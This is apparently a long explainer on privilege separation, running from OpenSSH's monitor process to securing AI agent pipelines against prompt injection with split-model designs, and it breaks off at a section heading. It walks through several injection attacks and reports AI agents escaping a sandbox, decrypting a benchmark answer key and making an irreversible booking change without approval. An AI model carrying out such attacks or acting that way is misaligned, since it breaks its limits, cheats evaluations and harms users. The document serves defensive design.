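# Building trustworthy pipelines from untrusted AI models with privilege separation

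## Privilege separation in ordinary software

Privilege separation is a computer security method that limits the damage a faulty program can do. The designer splits the program into a small part with power over the rest of the computer and a large part without it. The large part performs most of the program's tasks but must send the small part a request for anything that needs that power, so an attacker who takes over the large part gains little. Engineers developed the method for ordinary programs such as mail servers and login services. It is now also used in systems built from AI models, because these systems may read text written by strangers and also have permission to send messages or run code.

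A privilege is permission to do something that affects security, such as reading the password file. Unix, the family of operating systems on which much of this work took place, grants privileges coarsely. One account, the superuser, can access every process and file, and the other accounts can access far less. A program that needs only one of the superuser's powers therefore tends to hold all of them.

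OpenSSH, for example, is free software for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server needs superuser privileges to prove the computer's identity with a secret key (the host key), check passwords and open terminals for users. Because some of these tasks can arise at any point in a session, the process that handled each connection used to keep those privileges throughout. That process also interpreted data from the network, so a single programming error there could give control of the whole machine to someone who had never logged in.

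*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a redesign that removes this danger for most of the code. Other remedies suited the server poorly. Programming languages that rule out common memory errors were no help to a large existing C program. Confining the server from outside did not work well either, because an external mechanism cannot detect whether a user has logged in. It would have to allow everything that any logged-in user might legitimately do, and an intruder could then do the same.

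### How the two processes share a login

When a client connects, the server starts a process for that connection, called the monitor, which keeps its superuser privileges and creates a second process that gives them up. The second process confines itself to an empty directory in which it cannot create files, then changes its user and group IDs to numbers that no account uses. It reads nothing from the network until it has done this, and then it handles all network data. Unix protects each process's memory from unrelated users, so an attacker who takes control of the unprivileged process does not also gain control of the monitor.

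The two processes exchange messages over a private channel. Each request starts with its length and a number for its type. The monitor looks up the type in a table of requests valid at the current stage of the login, checks the request, carries it out and returns the result. If the request is not valid at that stage, the monitor shuts down and the session ends.

| Stage | What the unprivileged process may request | What the monitor returns |
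|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on encryption keys | Parameters for the key exchange, once | Suitable values from a file that the process cannot open |
| Agreeing on encryption keys | A signature that authenticates the exchange, once | The signature |
| Naming the user | A check of the user name, once | Whether the name is valid |
| Proving the user's identity | A check of a password, or of a public key and a signature made with it | Success or failure |
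| After login | Parameters and a signature for renewing the encryption keys | The values and the signature |
| After login | A terminal | An open handle to that terminal |

The monitor enforces the order of these stages. It rejects requests to check a password while the two sides are still agreeing on keys, and once they have finished, it accepts only a request to check the user name. An intruder in the unprivileged process can therefore make few valid requests at any one time. The monitor also checks independently whether a login has succeeded. For example, if the server sends the user a challenge, the monitor stores the challenge it created and checks the response against it, so a corrupted process cannot log the user in simply by reporting that the user has passed.

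An OpenSSH server proves its identity by using its host key to sign a digest of all the values it has exchanged with the client. The unprivileged process conducts this exchange and needs the signature. Provos and colleagues let it request a signature but not export the key, although the simplest design would have given it the key. An attacker who stole the key could pose as the server from any machine until the owner replaced it, whereas one who controls only the unprivileged process can obtain one signature before login and must break in again to get another. The rule of letting a process use a secret without revealing it applies well beyond OpenSSH. The developers have kept narrowing such requests. In version 10.5, released in August 2026, OpenSSH (2026) limited each host key to a single signature when the server answers a client's request for proof of its host keys.

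The hardest step comes when the login succeeds, because the unprivileged process should now act with the user's rights, but Unix gives it no portable way to change its identity. The process therefore packs up its state, including the encryption keys, message counters and unsent data, and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which takes on the user's identity and unpacks the state. Because the new process does the unpacking, corrupted data cannot harm the monitor. The monitor also opens the terminal device and passes the process a handle to it, which is a simple case of a capability token (an unforgeable permission for one named operation).

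### What the redesign cost and what it contained

The change to OpenSSH was small relative to its effect. Provos and colleagues altered about 950 of the program's 44,000 lines, or 2 percent, and added about 3,000. Afterwards, 17,589 of the 25,980 lines they counted as running in the server, or 67.7 percent, ran without special privilege. That count includes outside libraries; the share for OpenSSH's own code was 75 percent. The monitor had 900 lines, but the privileged side as a whole was more than nine times as large, and almost half of it belonged to OpenSSL, a library of cryptographic routines.

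The redesign caused no significant slowdown. On a laptop of the time, a login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and an uncompressed transfer of a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the margins given with the measurements. This is expected, because the channel between the two processes never carries large amounts of data.

To judge the gain in security, the three authors went back to known flaws and worked out where the faulty code would now run. Three of the flaws had allowed a stranger to become superuser without logging in:

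- an integer overflow in the CRC32 compensation attack detector, a function that processes network packets;
- a memory error in zlib, a compression library that OpenSSH uses;
- an error in the code for challenge-response authentication.

Two more bugs had allowed a logged-in user to become superuser. One was an off-by-one error in the code for channels, and the other was in the code that passed tickets for Kerberos, a system for proving identity across a network. In the new design, none of the five bugs gives an attacker superuser privileges. Someone who has not logged in and exploits one of the first three is confined to an empty directory and has no rights over files. A logged-in user who exploits either of the other two gains no rights beyond those of their own account.

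This conclusion is inferred from the layout of the code and was not tested with attacks. It is still useful evidence, because some of the flaws were unknown when the new version was written, so the design could not have been tailored to them. The zlib error is the strongest example of the five because it was in an external library, where an audit of OpenSSH's own source would not have found it.

From the line counts, Provos and colleagues estimate that two thirds of future programming errors will not lead to a gain in privilege, and that only the remaining third of the code needs intensive auditing. This back-of-the-envelope figure assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly over the code, and whether anything similar holds for AI models is a separate question. The figure also gives every line equal weight, although strangers can reach the code that handles network data far more easily than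 most other code. And it covers only how many errors the design confines. An error in the privileged third can still lead to a gain in privilege.

Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* describes such an error, CVE-2024-6387, through which a remote attacker could gain full superuser access without logging in. Qualys, the security company that discovered the flaw, says it is the first of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades. According to NopSec, another security company, the flaw is in the server's privileged code, which runs outside any sandbox, so privilege separation had no effect on it. Still, the long gap before it is fairly good evidence for the design.

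The paper also lists what an intruder in the unprivileged process can still do. The intruder can connect to other machines on the local network, some of which may trust the server because of its address. The intruder can also learn details such as the system time or the list of running processes, which may help in an attack on another service. Heavy computation can make the machine unusable unless the operator sets limits. Finally, the intruder can send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor, so the monitor checks every request strictly and its interface deserves the most careful audit.

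Later versions have worked on these gaps. One release sandboxed the process that strangers can reach before login, limiting what that process can access, as iTnews reported in *OpenSSH released, plays in sandbox*. Miller's *Splitting sshd* (2024) announced that the developers had begun to split the server into separate programs and eventually aimed to keep all privileged code in its own program. In its August 2026 release, the OpenSSH team reported that it was receiving many reports of security bugs found by AI models or with their help, and inferred that attackers can probably find the same bugs. That release also moved one check ahead of the code that interprets a user's public key, so that strangers can reach less of that code.

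### The older ideas behind the design

The principle at work in all this is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated it in 1975: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit when a question about misuse comes up. Least privilege was one of eight principles, which they offered because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. The other seven are these:

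- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, since normal use does not reveal unwanted ways in and people must find them by inspection.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule allows it. A mistake then tends to block a legitimate user, who will soon complain.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on the secrecy of keys or passwords, never on the secrecy of the mechanism.
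- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that different people or programs can hold them.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people use it correctly as a matter of routine.

"Separation of privilege" in this list means requiring two keys, as a bank deposit box does, whereas privilege separation in OpenSSH means dividing a program so that most of it runs without special privileges. The monitor's table of valid requests is closer to fail-safe defaults, because anything absent from the table is forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation meant that part of a design needed careful review.

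The monitor also has a precursor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report considers the threat of a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run any kind of program. It proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The reference monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

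Size matters because a small program is easier to analyze completely, and testing by attack can only reveal flaws. Anderson observed that when a team fails to break into a system, the system's security remains unknown. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, far too many for a complete analysis. The OpenSSH monitor is much closer to the ideal size, although its 900 lines depend on several thousand others that also run with privilege.

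Those other lines belong to the trusted computing base. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined the term as all the access control mechanisms for an operating system and treated it as an implementation of Anderson's reference monitor. Engineers now use it more broadly, for all the trusted components of a system. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the system's security, whether or not it deserves the trust. In OpenSSH, the base includes the monitor, the libraries that run with privilege and the operating system beneath them. Provos and colleagues assume that the operating system's interface and the cryptography are sound. Nibaldi advised designers to keep operations that are not strictly related to security out of the base, so that reviewers can concentrate on the security operations.

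A program can also misuse its privileges without the usual kind of programming error. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

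The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that acts with authority from two sources and cannot keep them apart. It held the operators' permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, and the operating system allowed any action that either permission covered. Hardy found no good way to fix this inside the compiler. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

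### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools, such as sending e-mail or running code. The model only takes in and produces text. To call a tool, it writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads this, carries out the operation and adds the result to the text the model receives next, until the task is finished. The model therefore receives the user's instructions together with the material the tools bring back, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in a web page or an e-mail as an instruction. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's e-mail, and one message says to forward all invoices to an unfamiliar address. If the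 model responds with a call to the e-mail tool, the software sends the invoices with the user's full authority. The agent has become a confused deputy, and its design repeats that of the old OpenSSH server, in which a single process both read what strangers sent and had the power to act on it.

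## Deciding which components to trust, and against what

The first step in designing a pipeline is to write a threat model, which names what the system must protect, what could cause harm, and what the designer assumes an attacker cannot do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that people who disagree about whether a defence works have often assumed different threats. The designer should therefore settle these assumptions before choosing defences.

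It is not enough to write that a model is untrusted. A designer may distrust a model for four reasons:

- Hostile text reaches an honest model, which then follows an outsider's instructions.
- The model itself pursues something its owner does not want.
- Someone has tampered with the supplier or with the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour.
- The model makes ordinary mistakes.

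*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send a victim a message with a hidden prompt. When the victim asked for a summary, Copilot would search for private data and encode it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link would send the data to the attacker.

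Other incidents involve no attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have identified a benchmark during a test to decrypt its answer key. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an August 2026 ABC News report that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such an act is a mistake or the pursuit of an unwanted aim.

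Official discussions of agents cover both tampering and mistakes. NIST, the US standards institute, lists poisoned training data and deliberately planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger) in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It puts all harm from uncompromised models into a single class. One reply, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), objects that an agent can be dangerous without having misaligned aims. Its signatories draw on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. In those runs, the same agent often produced different results on an identical task, and most agents could not tell which tasks they would fail.

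The four reasons call for different evidence, so it helps to keep them apart. Repeated tests can measure how often a model makes mistakes, since mistakes occur in tests much as they do in use. A model with unwanted aims may behave well only while someone is evaluating it, and a model with a backdoor passes every test that lacks the trigger. An outsider who writes hostile text can keep revising it until it works, so a low failure rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence.

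In the strict sense, a model is untrusted if the design assumes it may produce any output, whatever the cause. This assumption covers all four reasons, so the designer doesn't have to work out which one applies. It also limits what the system can safely let the model do, so many designers make a weaker assumption.

### Anthropic's three categories

Anthropic sorts the risks by who or what starts the harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour or external attackers. Model misbehaviour includes both unwanted aims and ordinary mistakes, because in each case the agent does something harmful that nobody requested. External attackers may use hostile text or conventional attacks on the software around the model. Anthropic's description omits tampered weights, which are a more pressing concern for a company that gets its models from someone else.

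None of the four reasons covers user misuse. A model can work as intended and still carry out a harmful request, so the designer must add the user to the threat model separately.

One attack can also fit two categories. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt mixed routine steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The text was hostile, but it came from a legitimate user, whose instructions the model is meant to follow. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment work against this kind of attack, such as blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

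### What each measure covers

A designer can divide the work between models and restrict the messages they exchange. Labels on data record its source or who may read it. Narrow authority permits only the operations that a task needs, and sandboxes confine any code the model runs. A checker is a program, another model or a person that judges a model's output before it takes effect. The table shows what each measure does when it works as intended.

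| Measure | Hostile text | Unwanted aims | Tampering | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Keeps the model that reads strangers' text away from tools | Contains the model that reads, but not the one that chooses actions | As for unwanted aims; using two suppliers helps | Contains errors in reading, but not in planning |
| Restricting messages | Stops instructions from passing between models, but not false values | Leaves less room for hidden signals | May keep a trigger from reaching the model | Rejects malformed answers, but not plausible wrong ones |
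| Labels | Block risky actions that untrusted data has influenced | Can keep secrets in, but allow harmful acts based on trusted data | As for unwanted aims | Prevent some accidental disclosures |
| Narrow authority | Limits harm to misuse of the permitted operations | Same limit | Same limit | Same limit |
| Sandboxes | Limit harm to what the code can reach | Same limit, unless the model finds a way out | As for unwanted aims | Same limit |
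| Checkers | Catch some attacks, but the same text may deceive the checker | Catch some harm, but the model may shape its output to pass | As for unwanted aims; a shared supplier is a further weakness | Catch many errors, since nobody designed them to deceive |

Narrow authority and sandboxes give much the same protection in every column because they do not depend on why the model misbehaves. Anthropic gives the example of a credential that never enters the sandbox, so it cannot be stolen from there, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Labels and the division of work are strongest against hostile text, but they leave a gap if the model that chooses the actions is itself at fault.

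### Most published defences assume an honest model

Research on agent security has concentrated on hostile text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which analyses 78 papers on attacks and defences, defines the threat as untrusted inputs that manipulate the model's output. In the threat model that *Adaptive Evaluation* describes as standard in this literature, the attacker controls at least one source of content, knows the defence and can refine the attack against it, but does not control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, and *AgentSecBench* (2026), which proposes a test, also assume that the attacker does not control the weights. *APEX* (2026) treats the user's task, the tool registry and the defence itself as trusted.

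In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels to decide which actions an agent may take. They treat the user's messages, the models, the tool descriptions and the system messages (the developer's standing instructions) as trusted. Suppose an agent reads only reports from trusted colleagues and then writes a summary for the user's manager. A rule against acting on untrusted data would not stop a model that chose to falsify the summary, because all the data it read was trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that models make mistakes that can have similar consequences even when all the data is trusted.

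*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes a much less dependable model, one that may obey anything it has read and may compute the inputs to its tool calls from everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. The paper still assumes that the attacker cannot control the plan, the monitor or the trusted inputs, so if a model writes the plan, that model must be honest.

Designers can reasonably assume the model is honest when hostile text is the main danger, and this assumption lets the agent do more. But a good result under that assumption does not carry over to a pipeline whose owner doubts the model itself.

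### Trusting a model because it is weak

A designer who distrusts a strong model still needs something to check its work, and fixed rules cannot judge every kind of output. One option is to treat a weaker model as trusted and use it to do the checking. The case for trusting it depends on what it can do and how long people have used it.

A weak model can do less harm on its own initiative. Anthropic observes that less capable models tend to misread situations and make obvious errors. More capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. A weak model would also have more trouble carrying out or concealing a long plan. An older model has usually been used and tested more, so its owner knows more about how it fails.

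The Princeton researchers give some support to this view. They treat reliability as independent of capability, so a less capable system can be highly reliable on tasks that suit it. They also found that larger models can be less consistent because they have more ways to approach a task. A small model that only sorts messages into a few categories may therefore be a sound choice. Anthropic writes that a small, fast model can be enough for inspecting what tools return.

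However, a model's weakness is evidence only of what it can do, not of how well it will behave. The harm it can cause also depends on its position in the pipeline. A weak model that can approve payments needs no skill to approve a fraudulent one. A model's track record covers only the conditions in which people have used it, so years of sorting ordinary mail are little evidence of how it would judge work that a stronger model had written to persuade it. An old model can also be tampered with.

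A weak model may also be easier to deceive because it tends to misread situations. Tests can hide this problem, since an agent that can hardly carry out its user's instructions may also be unable to carry out an attacker's. *CapLite* (2026) compared defences on 97 user tasks and 949 pairings of a task with an attack, using the same small model for every role within each defence. In some combinations of model and defence, no attack reached its goal, but several of these combinations completed fewer than 10 percent of legitimate tasks. This happened with four models under a defence called DRIFT and with one under another called CaMeL. The absence of successful attacks in these cases is poor evidence that the agent resists deception.

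A designer can therefore reasonably trust a weak model against one threat but not another. They might accept that a small checker has no harmful plans of its own, but still assume that hostile text can control its verdict. The threat model should record both judgements.

### Bernstein's case against least privilege

Narrow authority is an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) calls this principle "fundamentally wrong". Bernstein wrote qmail, a widely used mail server, and in 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in it. Ten years later nobody had found one. Although qmail ran as several processes with limited privileges, Bernstein concluded that those limits had not helped. He thought qmail was secure because it had little code and few bugs.

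Bernstein's objection depends on a strict definition, under which code is untrusted only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements, however badly it behaves. Taking away some of a program's privileges often does not achieve this. His example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it could not read the disk, but an attacker who exploited a bug in it could still falsify later address lookups and so hijack the user's web connections. Confining the helper therefore did not reduce the need to fix the bug.

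Bernstein prefers to reduce the amount of trusted code. Suppose a program extracts the sender's address from an e-mail. An interpreter can restrict the program to reading that message and outputting one string. An attacker who takes over the program can choose the string, but whoever wrote the message could already do that. With this restriction, the program is untrusted in Bernstein's sense, and its bugs don't matter to security.

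This works because the data comes from one source. If a program or AI model handles messages from several people, one of them may be able to corrupt what the others sent. A model that reads a single message and returns its sender can be untrusted in this strict sense, but a model that summarises a whole inbox cannot, even if it has no tools, because one hostile message could lead it to misreport all the others.

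Least privilege is useful despite Bernstein's objection because designers do not know where all the flaws are. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for dividing software, calls it the last line of defence when protections fail or flaws are unknown. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) showed, for example, that an attacker could exploit qmail to take over accounts by sending one enormous message. Another researcher had reported the underlying bug in 2005, but Bernstein dismissed it because the part of qmail that receives mail normally runs under a low memory limit. The part that delivers mail had the same bug and no such limit by default.

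The attack gave access to any user's account except the superuser's and a few system accounts. Separation had kept the attacker from controlling the whole machine, but it had not protected users' files and mail, which were what Bernstein cared about protecting. He replied that he had long stated the assumption about memory, and he recommended a memory limit for every qmail service.

The argument for least privilege is stronger for AI models than it was for qmail. Bernstein could hope to remove the bugs from a small amount of trusted code, but no one knows how to remove every failure from a model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard refuses improper requests 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. A designer should first follow Bernstein and take as many components as possible out of the trusted group, then use least privilege to limit the damage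 from those that remain in it.

### How to list the trusted computing base

Bernstein's definition also gives a practical test for finding a pipeline's trusted computing base:

1. Write down the security requirements, such as "no invoice leaves the company without the user's approval".
2. List everything that can influence an action, from the user's request to the tool that carries it out. Include text and settings as well as models and programs.
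3. For each item, imagine that an attacker controls it completely. If the attacker could then break a requirement, the item is trusted.
4. Beside each trusted item, note which threats the design trusts it against, what evidence supports this, and who can change it.

The list will usually include the model that chooses actions and the text that guides it, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Settings and stored memory belong on the list too. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which hostile text made Amp, a programming agent, edit its own settings file so that it could run harmful commands without approval. In another, hostile text planted instructions in the memory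 of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker.

Parsers, the programs that turn text into structured data or commands, are easy to overlook. One converts the model's text into tool calls, and another may be in the program that displays the output. In an attack on command-line tools, the model produced special character sequences that the user's terminal interpreted as commands. A trust check can also come too late. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a downloaded project could run an attacker's commands first.

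A proxy, which passes on or blocks network traffic, is a trusted component whenever it enforces a rule. A proxy in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable and that its custom proxy had failed. Newly written components therefore deserve especially careful review.

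All this depends on the processor and the software that enforces the separation, and often on the operating system, compiler and libraries. Anyone who approves actions is also part of the trusted base. So is a secondary agent if the main agent gives its reports more weight than raw tool results, because an attacker who manipulates the secondary agent then has more influence over the main agent.

The list holds only for particular versions of these components. The operator of a remote tool can change how it works after the user has approved it, and a new model may fail differently from the old one. The designer should repeat the test whenever a model, prompt, tool or rule changes.

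## Dividing the work between models

An ordinary agent uses one model both to read untrusted text and to choose what to do next. A designer can split this work in several ways. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns and applies them to ten example applications. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language models, so each pattern rules out some tasks to protect the rest.

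The table lists the patterns roughly from most restrictive to most flexible. Context minimisation comes last because it deals with a different danger, hostile text in the user's own request, and a designer can combine it with the others.

| Pattern | Who reads untrusted text | Who chooses the actions | What an attacker can still change | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | No model, unless the request itself is hostile | A model, from a fixed menu | The menu item, if the attacker writes the request | Those in which a model must read a result |
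| Map-reduce | One isolated model per document | A program, or a second model that sees only short answers in a fixed format | The answer about the attacker's own document | Those that combine the text of several documents |
| Plan-then-execute | The planning model, after it has fixed the plan | The same model, before it reads anything untrusted | Any input that the plan leaves open | Those in which one result decides the next step |
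| Dual model | A quarantined model without tools | A privileged model that sees only the names of variables | The contents of the variables | Those in which the privileged model must know what a variable contains |
| Code-then-execute | Quarantined models that a program calls | A privileged model, which writes the program in advance | The contents of the variables, and which branch of the program runs | Those with steps that the program does not provide for |
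| Context minimisation | The model that turns the user's message into a query | The same model | The query, and so what the answer covers | Those in which the answer must respond to the user's exact wording |

### From a fixed menu to a fixed plan

In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list. A shop's chatbot, for example, might send customers a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. Ordinary software carries out the action and the model never sees the result, so text planted in a document or web page cannot influence it. However, developers must write every action in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that an assistant that sorts a user's files by their content would lose most of the benefit of having a model under this pattern.

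The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of spreading a large computation over many machines. For example, if an agent must find this month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no, and a second model sends the files marked yes. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can then do no more than get that file marked yes, which a forged invoice could also achieve. This limit holds only if the second model attaches the files without reading them. The pattern also suits screening job applications, where one model scores each CV against set criteria and a program ranks the scores. Applicants can inflate their own scores but cannot lower anyone else's.

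Plan-then-execute lets the model read results only after it has fixed the list of tool calls. The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. If a plan for tidying tax documents permits any search and any move, an injected instruction can make the model find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Some attacks don't need an injected instruction. *SPA* (2026), which proposes another plan-first design, points out that the agent may follow the user's intended steps exactly and still send money to an attacker's bank account, because the account number came from untrusted data.

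Context minimisation removes text that the model no longer needs. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query's results, so the instruction is gone by the time the model states a price. But some of it may survive in anything the model wrote before the deletion. For example, if a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then rewords the doctor's answer, the summary can carry injected text into the rewording step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the summary too, or restricting it to fixed fields.

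### Willison's privileged and quarantined models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the dual-model design. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the actions. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison expects it to "go rogue at any moment", so the design treats it as untrusted. The controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models. It runs the tools, stores their results as variables and passes the privileged model only the variables' names.

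If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the system works as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches the latest e-mail and assigns the result to `VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the e-mail and stores its text under that name.
4. The privileged model requests a summary of `VAR1` from the quarantined model.
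5. The controller inserts the e-mail's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the output as `VAR2`. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
6. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary in its place when it displays the reply.

If an e-mail contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. The controller must never pass the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, even after several other models have processed it, because the text could contain a further injection. Willison allows one exception, for output that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

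Designers can easily break this rule while keeping the pattern's name. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model is instructed to copy only plain facts such as file names and numbers. Security then depends on that model following its instructions while it reads hostile text, an assumption Willison's design avoids.

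A hostile e-mail can also target the user by making the quarantined model write a summary that urges them to paste private data into a website. If the controller displays images, an image's web address in the summary can leak data as soon as the image loads, so the controller should display only links and images from approved sites. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complex to build, makes the user's experience worse, and loses its protection if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

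### Sending today's schedule to the boss

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe" to compare two of the patterns. Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation for today. Its description contains instructions to forward the user's mail to an outside address and to tell John that the budget meeting is cancelled. An undefended agent reads the description and may do both.

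With plan-then-execute, the model first commits to two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that sends an e-mail to John's address with the body left blank. The agent then reads the calendar and fills in the body. It cannot change the recipient, and it cannot forward the mail because the plan has no call for that. But the model that writes the body has read the invitation, so it may still tell John that the meeting is cancelled.

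With code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a short program before anything opens the calendar:

```
entries = read_calendar(day="today")
message = quarantined_model("List these by time", entries)
send_email(to="john.doe@example.com", body=message)
```

The false sentence can reach John even though the privileged model never reads the invitation and the quarantined model has no tools. The quarantined model writes `message`, and the program sends whatever it contains. The e-mail comes from the user's account, so John has little reason to doubt it. It could also carry a phishing link, or an injection aimed at John's assistant. Ordinary code could format the entries instead, but the e-mail would still include the invitation's title, which a stranger wrote.

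The damage would be worse if the e-mail were a reply to the attacker, because a quarantined model with access to private data could hide some of it in the text, for example in invisible characters. It would also be worse if the program had to find John's address in an old e-mail, because an attacker might be able to substitute another address. CaMeL and FIDES, two later systems based on the dual-model design, also track where each value came from and can refuse to send to an untrusted address. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that controls on actions do not prevent harm that consists only of misleading text.

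### ACE: planning without seeing the tools

A planner that reads no web pages or e-mails may still read the descriptions of its tools, and an attacker may have written one of them. In *ACE* (2026), Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrate this on IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each app separately. They installed two apps that calculate fares. One app's description included an instruction not to use the other, and the planner left the other out. In a second attack, the malicious app's output made the system report an inflated fare for the other app.

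The Abstract-Concrete-Execute design assumes that an attacker may control everything about an app, including its description, code and output. It handles a request in three phases.

The abstract planner is a model that receives the user's request and, optionally, a trusted note about the system's purpose. It invents the apps the task needs, without being told which apps the user has installed, and gives each one a name, a description, and input and output types. For a request to summarise a file, it might invent one app that loads a document and another that summarises text. It then writes a program that uses these apps, in a reduced form of Python that has conditions and loops but no access to files or the network.

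The concrete planner matches each invented app to an installed one. It first uses a similarity score to remove irrelevant apps. A model then compares the invented app with each remaining app separately, so one app's description cannot affect how the model judges the others. Software also rejects the program if it breaks the user's rules on where private data may go.

In the execution phase, the program and each app run in separate containers, isolated environments with only the permissions they need. Trusted software called the orchestrator carries data between them and checks its type. When the malicious fare app returned a sentence instead of a number, the system reported a type error for that app and still displayed the other app's fare.

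Li, Mallick and colleagues tested the design on three benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which a tool the user needs returns text meant to make the agent call an attacker's tool. The system never ran an attacker's tool in these cases, whichever model did the planning. It called the tool the user needed in 83.6 percent of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, it ran attackers' tools in 3 of 2,000 trials. The researchers do not count these as security failures, because the injected text did not cause the calls and the tools suited the request. A user might disagree, since a malicious app with an accurate description of a useful function can still receive the user's data and return false results.

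The first two benchmarks simulate their tools and do not check whether the answers are correct. The third, from the software company LangChain, checks the answers but contains no attacks. With GPT-4.1, the system got 95 percent of the typing tasks with a single tool right, 80 percent of those with 26 tools, and 85.7 percent of the questions about a small database. Requests took between 12 and 21 seconds and cost between 1 and 27 cents each. The results on the first two benchmarks are strong evidence that injected text cannot add a step to the plan. They are much weaker evidence about false values, because the security score counts only whether an attacker's tool ran.

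### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking the user when data gains power

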